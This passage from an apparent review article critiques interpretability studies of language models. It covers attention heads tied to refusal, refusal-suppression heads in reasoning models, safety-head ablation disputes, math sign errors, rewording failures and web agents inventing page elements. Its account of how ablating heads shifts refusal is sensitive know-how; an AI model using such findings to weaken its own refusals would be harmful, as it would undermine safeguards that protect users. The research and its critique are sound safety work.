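Suppose the four letters start with 97% of the probability between them, and ablation lowers their logits equally. When the correct letter falls from 0.77 to 0.65, the letters' total falls to 82%, and the remaining tokens become about six times as likely. "I" would then rise from 0.0075 to 0.045, close to the reported 0.05, even if the ablation had no specific effect on refusal. The 97% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the experiment needs another control, such as the probabilities of "The" and "To", which begin most of Llama's open answers that aren't refusals.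 If these words also became six times as likely, the ablation would only have weakened the model's preference for a letter.

The heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the correct letter's probability jumps, which further limits the result. They probably help write out a letter the model has already selected, so removing them cannot show whether the earlier selection prevented a refusal from forming.

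#### One token as a measure of refusal

For open questions, the first token is a good indicator of refusal. "I" began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. There were almost nine times as many other responses as refusals, so about 13% of the responses that began with "I" were not refusals.

Epifantsev and colleagues used only open-ended answers to check whether a reply beginning with "I" is a refusal. When the prompt lists answer options, such a reply could continue "think the answer is B", particularly after an ablation that makes single-letter replies less likely. Generating and reading whole replies would show how many are refusals.

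#### The result in Qwen

In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of ablation had much less effect on the correct letter, and the refusal tokens stayed near zero. The difference along the refusal direction was also weak. Qwen refused so few open questions that these comparisons used small samples, with 40 questions that it answered correctly in multiple-choice form and 27 that it got wrong.

Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama. They also mention that refusal did not re-emerge under a letter-forcing system prompt, which suggests the result may depend on the exact prompt. The effect of the letter-only instruction did appear in both models.

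### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

Even without the head experiment, the models' replies show that a multiple-choice score measures whether a model can pick out hazardous information, not whether it would refuse to supply that information to a user. A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether refusal works.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results for open questions alongside multiple-choice scores. They cite earlier work in which changing the format moved scores on other safety benchmarks by 5 to 20 percentage points. The recommendation is sensible, but the open version of WMDP is a limited test of refusal. Such a test needs requests that the model clearly ought to decline, and many of the WMDP questions may be too indirect for that. Llama answered them about 90% of the time.

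### Refusal signals that drop after reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so a refusal signal can appear early and disappear before the answer. To look for this, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations just before the reply. It distinguished refusals from ordinary answers with over 95% accuracy. The team then applied it at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

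In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the value found in safer models. It then fell sharply at the fixed template tokens that end the reasoning, a drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Safer models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. Their classifier can't establish this, because it was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. It may have learned to detect harmful content, which Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal. It was also trained only on the final position, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning are harder to interpret. The results suggest that the models recognised something harmful,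 but not that they ever intended to refuse. Training the classifier only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would test the stronger claim.

#### The heads blamed for the drop

To find the cause, Yin and colleagues projected each head's output at the closing tokens onto the classifier's weights. This works like direct logit attribution, with the classifier in place of the unembedding matrix. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

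Removing the top 3% of heads on this measure reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%. For comparison, the two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that the study later fine-tuned initially gave harmful responses to 31% to 32% of direct harmful requests. The refusal score also rose, but the selection method made that likely, so the drop in harmful responses is better evidence that the heads matter.

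It is less clear that removing these heads repairs the model. The study reports no ablation of random heads, and it doesn't test the ablated models on general knowledge or harmless requests, so they may have become worse at everything or begun refusing too much. The safety measure counts harmful outputs, so an incoherent reply would count as a success. Removing many heads can make the text collapse, so Yin and colleagues took steps to keep generation stable and removed no more than 3% of heads when generating replies. They also acknowledge that an intervention on one behaviour may damage others and that self-repair can limit its effect.

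#### Retraining instead of ablation

For these reasons, Yin and colleagues prefer retraining to ablation. From about 40,000 safety-training examples, they selected the 700 on which the refusal score dropped most, then fine-tuned the two distilled models on them. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

| Safety training | Harmful responses to direct requests | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning |
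|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0 / 3.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |
| All examples | 2.5 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |

The small set achieves most of the safety gain with less loss of accuracy. However, the study doesn't compare it with 700 randomly chosen examples, so the benefit of selecting by the size of the drop is unknown. Retraining also changes the whole model, so its success is weak evidence about whether the suppression heads caused the original failures.

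### The dispute over safety heads

The heads that Yin and colleagues removed worked against refusal. Other researchers have looked for heads that support it, and they disagree about whether refusal depends on only a few.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported that ablating a single head made Llama-2-7b-chat respond to 16 times as many harmful queries. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found refusal concentrated in a small share of heads. It proposed randomly switching heads off during training to spread refusal across more of them, and models trained this way resisted attacks better while remaining generally useful. By contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that removing up to 20 heads it had ranked as safety-relevant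 changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model.

These findings can all be correct, because the studies ranked heads in different ways and did not all use the same models. A head can score highly on a measure of safety relevance without affecting the reply, so a null result for one list of heads doesn't rule out an effect from ablating another. Other heads may also compensate for the ablated ones. Even when ablating a single head has a large effect, many other components may carry out the refusal, using information that head supplies.

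*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a process in which some attention heads detect harmful content, MLP neurons pass the signal on, and later heads promote a refusal. Removing the detection heads reduced the later heads' contribution to refusal more than removing random heads did. Removing the neurons reduced it even more, so a search restricted to attention heads would miss an important part of the process.

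The experiment supports the claim that the detection heads and neurons influence later refusal heads, but it falls short of the definitive causal proof the study calls it. It measured a contribution inside the model, not how many requests the model refused, and the random heads could come from any layer.

None of these studies compares the rankings on the same model and prompts, with controls from the same layers and a check that the replies remain coherent. This makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods. If the training method proposed by Huang and colleagues works as described, the number of heads that refusal depends on would vary with how developers trained the model, so there may be no general answer.

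## Errors that no small set of heads explains

A refusal or a multiple-choice answer usually shows in the first token of the reply, but in a long calculation the wrong token may appear well into an otherwise correct solution. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the source of such errors in mathematics and found no single head responsible for them.

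In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix by alternately adding and subtracting four terms. It wrote a minus before the third term, where the rule requires a plus, so the term contributed +120 instead of −120 and the model answered 323 instead of 83. The rest of its arithmetic was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues collected such errors from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Besides determinants, they used integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a minus sign each time the model applies it. They used 1,000 solutions, some correct and some not, to choose which layers to test, and wrote down their predictions before scoring 2,253 new solutions. Of the 29 predictions, 23 held. In every test, they fed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign, and measured or changed activations only at that token.

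### When the sign becomes readable

Agarwal and colleagues used the logit lens at each layer to measure the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of determinant errors, depending on the model, and for 70% to 100% of integration errors. These figures exclude solutions whose final lead was under 2 logits, about a third of the determinant errors.

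Correct signs also peaked late, except in Gemma's determinants. On simple subtraction problems, the sign peaked in the last quarter every time in four of the five models. The late peak therefore reflects when a model writes a sign, whether or not the sign is correct.

The ordinary logit lens can miss information from earlier layers, as it did with the user's opinion in the sycophancy experiments. An error from an earlier layer could therefore have gone undetected in the middle of the network, contrary to what Agarwal and colleagues argue.

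The lens can also make a decision appear too early. In 28 of Qwen's determinant errors, the minus sign's lead was largest before the first layer. The token before the sign was usually "})", whose embedding favours a minus by almost 5 logits. This lead disappeared in the middle layers, and the minus took a lasting lead only at 95% to 99% of the model's depth. Locating these decisions by the highest point on the curve would have placed them at the start.

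### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

Direct logit attribution assigned most of the lead to the MLPs of a few late layers. To see what these layers do, Agarwal and colleagues compared solutions where the model wrote a plus with those where it wrote a minus. They describe three roles:

- A stamp pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes.
- An amplifier pushes towards the sign that the model writes, whether plus or minus.
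- A rescue layer opposes a stamp when the model writes a plus.

The table shows how much each of two MLPs contributed, on average, to the logit lead of the sign the model wrote on determinant errors. A negative number in the first column means the MLP pushed towards minus although the model wrote a plus.

| MLP | Model wrote plus | Model wrote minus | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 | −0.72 | +1.74 | Stamp |
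| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | +2.99 | +1.13 | Amplifier |

Qwen has a second stamp at layer 78 and a rescue layer at layer 77, between the two stamps. On this account, Qwen writes a wrong minus sign when the rescue layer fails to outweigh the stamps. The stamp at layer 78 was already in the base model before instruction tuning. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it comes from mathematical text, which marks negative results with a minus sign but usually omits the plus sign from positive ones. They have not measured this in any training data.

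The "stamp" label is more informative than "amplifier". A stamp layer pushes towards minus even when the model writes a plus, so it can't just be passing on the model's choice. An amplifier layer pushes towards whichever sign the model writes, so it could be passing on that choice or working out the sign itself, and attribution can't distinguish the two. The roles aren't always stable either. One late Gemma layer looked like a stamp on wrong determinants and like an amplifier on correct ones.

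### What removing heads and layers changed

Agarwal and colleagues ablated between 5 and 12 candidate heads, one at a time, for most combinations of model and task. The largest drop in the wrong sign's lead was 1.01 logits, for a Gemma head on integration errors in the discovery data. Removing the same head lowered the lead by only 0.45 logits on the held-out errors. In Qwen, they also zeroed all the attention in layer 77 at once, which repaired none of 191 determinant errors.

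The evidence supports the claim that none of the tested late heads writes the sign alone, but not the paper's broader conclusion that attention does not carry the sign. Information about which term comes next must still reach the final position through attention, and earlier heads could have moved it there before the tested layers ran.

One of their own results also suggests that attention plays a role in Phi. Subtracting the sign's direction from two MLPs while zeroing the attention that supported the written sign lowered the lead on determinants by 6.7 logits. Subtracting three times as much from the MLPs without changing attention lowered it by about 9. If the effect is proportional to the amount subtracted, the MLPs account for about 3 of the 6.7 logits and attention for the rest.

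Removing the sign component from single MLPs had little effect outside Llama. In Llama, removing it from five late MLPs together lowered the average lead on integration errors from 14.6 to 7.5 logits, while removing it from random sets of five lowered the lead by 0.3. But the lead changed sign in only 1 of the 21 errors.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this pattern as redundancy, in which self-repair hides each layer's effect. In Llama, however, adding the layers' separate effects explains most of it. Removing the two strongest layers separately lowered the lead by 3.5 and 2.6 logits, a total of 6.1, compared with 7.1 when all five layers were removed together.

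### Steering the sign

To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues built a direction from the unembedding matrix:

d = (row for minus) − (row for plus)

After adjusting d for the final normalisation's gains and scaling it to length 1, they subtracted it from the MLP output m in two late layers:

m_new = m − α (m · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d. Setting α = 3 reverses the component and doubles it, so an output that pushed towards minus by 2 pushes towards plus by 4. The main results use α = 3, so they show the effect of this reversal, which is a stronger intervention than ablation.

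This changed 13 of the 14 wrong minus signs in the held-out integration problems in Llama, and 3 of 68 in Phi. The table gives percentages for the discovery and held-out data combined, with determinants first and integration second.

| Model | Errors peaking late | Wrong minus changed | Correct minus changed | Correct plus changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 / 97 | 35 / 81 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
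| Mistral-Small-24B | 95 / 95 | 34 / 76 | 63 / 75 | 79 / 93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 / 70 | 39 / 54 | 59 / 37 | 10 / 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 / 100 | 28 / 37 | 42 / 0 | 0 / – |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 / 100 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so the choice of direction matters. But d is the logit difference between the two signs and was applied close to the output, so some movement in the lead was almost guaranteed.

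The intervention also doesn't distinguish wrong signs from correct ones. On determinants, it changed a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones in every model except Phi, where it changed hardly any of either. Using it to repair errors would require knowing in advance which signs were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the direction represents "minus" and contains no information about correctness.

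#### Why Phi resisted

The evidence for the paper's title comes mainly from Phi, whose errors peaked late most consistently and changed least under steering. Agarwal and colleagues describe steering as having almost no causal effect there. Yet it reduced the lead of Phi's wrong minus signs on determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, more than in any other model. That lead was much larger in Phi to begin with, averaging about 19.5 logits on the held-out determinant errors, so the minus sign usually stayed ahead. Counting only changed signs misses this reduction, just as measuring only accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation.

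A larger dose doesn't fully solve the problem, since even doses fitted to each case changed only about half of Phi's signs. Phi also writes the sign across about 15 late layers. In the paper, "localisation" means that the lens reading peaks in the last quarter of the network. If it meant that a few components write the sign, Phi would be the least localised of the five models.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers. Their figures don't fit this well, because Llama, the clearest amplifier, was easier to steer than Qwen, the clearest stamp. The size of the lead that steering has to overcome looks like a better predictor.

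### Localisation and editing

An earlier study found a similar gap in the opposite direction, with changes that worked in places where localisation had found little. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. They located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
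2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. For the city where the Space Needle stands, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Restore the saved MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact has to be edited where the model stores it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing restored the most probability.

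Tracing results barely helped predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so there was more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

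Editing can change a model's answer from a layer other than those where tracing finds the original information. One explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so several layers together supply the information for an answer, and a strong enough change in another layer can override them.

Together with the results for Phi, this means that finding where a model writes an answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing that answer. Neither study tested this for individual attention heads, and Hase and colleagues used only short factual prompts and two models of up to six billion parameters. Locating an answer and changing it can still go together, as in the sycophancy experiments, where zeroing a few early heads removed most of the agreement.

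### The same question in different words

Rewording a problem offers another test and, unlike the sign errors, can give both a correct and an incorrect run on the same problem. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded 677 school mathematics problems by either replacing the characters' names or changing how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The correct answers stayed the same, but three models often went from a right answer to a wrong one.

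They applied the logit lens to both versions and recorded the first layer where the top token differed. In all three models, the top tokens diverged about two layers earlier, on average, when the answer went wrong than when it didn't. The difference is real but predicts failure poorly. Given one problem of each kind, choosing the one with the earlier divergence identified the failure 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

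For 60 failures per model, they then patched activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time. They also zeroed each layer's whole attention output or whole MLP output. In the table, a failure counts as restored if the intervention worked in at least one layer.

| Model | Problems that went from right to wrong | Restored by patching | Restored by zeroing one MLP layer | Best repair rate |
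|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localised and Mistral's distributed. They call Qwen's failures entangled because patching did not work on that model and zeroing MLPs restored slightly more answers than zeroing attention.

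The Qwen result can't support this label until it is explained. The patches covered the token positions where the two versions diverged. If those positions held the reworded tokens, patching them in the first layer would almost recreate the original problem, which Qwen had answered correctly. If they included the final position, patching it in the last layer would restore the original next token. Either way, at least some correct answers should have returned. Names of different lengths can shift all the later tokens, so poor alignment between the two prompts may account for some of the failures.

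The ablation counts have a different weakness. Each failure had around 30 chances to be corrected, one per layer, and an answer that changes when "$5" becomes "5 dollars" may change back under almost any disturbance. Zeroing layers on problems the model got right both times would show how easily its answers change.

Han and colleagues tested their categories by trying to repair the failures. The best method in each model was steering with the average difference between the original and reworded runs, although fine-tuning a few layers did equally well in Qwen. Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as predicted, but the difference between Llama (27 of 222 repaired) and Qwen (14 of 195) could be due to chance. Each category also contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the ranking.

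In Llama, patching restored 72% of the failures, while the best general repair fixed 12%. A patch uses activations from the correct run of the same problem, which a general repair does not have. A failure that is easy to localise by patching can therefore still be hard to correct.

### Web agents that invent page elements

An AI agent acts over several steps, and each action changes what it sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At every step, the prompt included a list of available actions and an instruction to choose one. Across 300 tasks, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box when it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

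Aghzal and colleagues applied the logit lens at the point where the model names the page element. From layer 21 of 28 onwards, the readings for failed actions converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", while those for valid actions converged on names from the page. At layer 24, the lens often showed the Chinese word for "search" before the English one, which suggests that the model represented the general concept of searching before it selected a word. Since these are the last layers before the output, the readings mostly show what the model is about to write and give little evidence of the cause.

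#### Changing heads and MLPs

The experimenters first took valid actions and either added random noise to one attention head at a time or multiplied one MLP layer's output by ten. They did not zero any heads. Most heads had little effect. The strongest changes to MLPs did produce invalid names, but these were often strings such as "VAR" followed by a long row of digits, nothing like the names the model usually invents. Such a test can show which components the model needs to produce a valid answer, but not which ones push it towards "Search".

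Strengthening some heads and weakening some MLPs corrected few failures. The best of about 40 combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions but broke 2.4% of the valid ones. At the original mix of actions, that would lower the share of invented actions only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Even this improvement is probably overestimated, because it comes from the best of so many combinations.

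Tripling a head's output helps if the head supports the right element. If a few heads were promoting "Search", tripling their output would make the error worse, and zeroing it might correct the action. The study shows that the boosts it tried had little benefit, but leaves open whether removing a small set of heads would help more.

#### Steering and the prompt's format

Steering worked much better. Aghzal and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate invented from valid actions, then pushed the residual stream towards the valid side just before the model named the element. At layer 17, this fixed 85% of invented actions and broke 7% of valid ones, which would lower the overall share of invented actions to about 9.5%. The percentages are consistent with small samples of 41 invented and 129 valid actions. A "fixed" action only has to appear on the list, so it may still be useless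 for the task.

The same direction was less effective when the prompt presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON. The share of fixed actions fell from 85% to 58%, while the share broken stayed at 7%. Part of what the classifier learned was therefore specific to the format. A developer who redesigned the prompt would have to retest the correction and perhaps retrain it.

### Why agents strain both methods

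An agent's failed action and a successful one rarely form a contrast pair, because they usually come from different websites and tasks and have different histories. A divergence between their lens curves could therefore have many causes. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build closer pairs by deleting the action the model had chosen and running the model again. The model invented an element in only 38% of these cases and chose another valid action in the rest.

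The 38% may be enough, although they treat this as a failure of the method. Chen and colleagues kept only a similar share of their questions in the sycophancy study. An experimenter could do the same with saved copies of web pages, replacing the chosen action with another of the same length to keep the tokens aligned. This would produce usable pairs for a single step, although the selected cases might not represent all inventions.

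Failures that develop over several steps are harder to study. After one deletion, the model named the same element on the next step in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. Any patch after that point would insert activations from one situation into a different one. Mean ablation has a similar problem, because an average over many unrelated pages may not be neutral for any of them.

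The source of the information also changes as the agent works. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, so its name appeared in the record of past actions as well as in the current list. Corrupting the list then made little difference, because the model could copy the name from its history. A head that matters on the first visit to a page may not matter on the second, and averaging over both visits would make its effect look weak.

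Finally, the cause may precede the visible error by many tokens. A classifier that read only the end of the prompt, before any output, ranked an upcoming invented action above an upcoming valid one 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the error is already determined by that point. The classifier could instead be detecting pages where invented actions are common, such as those without a search box. Steering at that position gives their view some support, since it fixed up to 41.5% of the invented actions, though it also broke 10.8% of the valid ones.

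The prompt also told the model to write a one-sentence thought before each action. If that thought says the agent will search for a car, the word "Search" follows naturally, and a lens reading at the page element only reflects a plan already in the text. Ablating heads at that point doesn't change the thought, so an experimenter looking for the cause would have to start before the model writes it, and possibly at an earlier step of the task.
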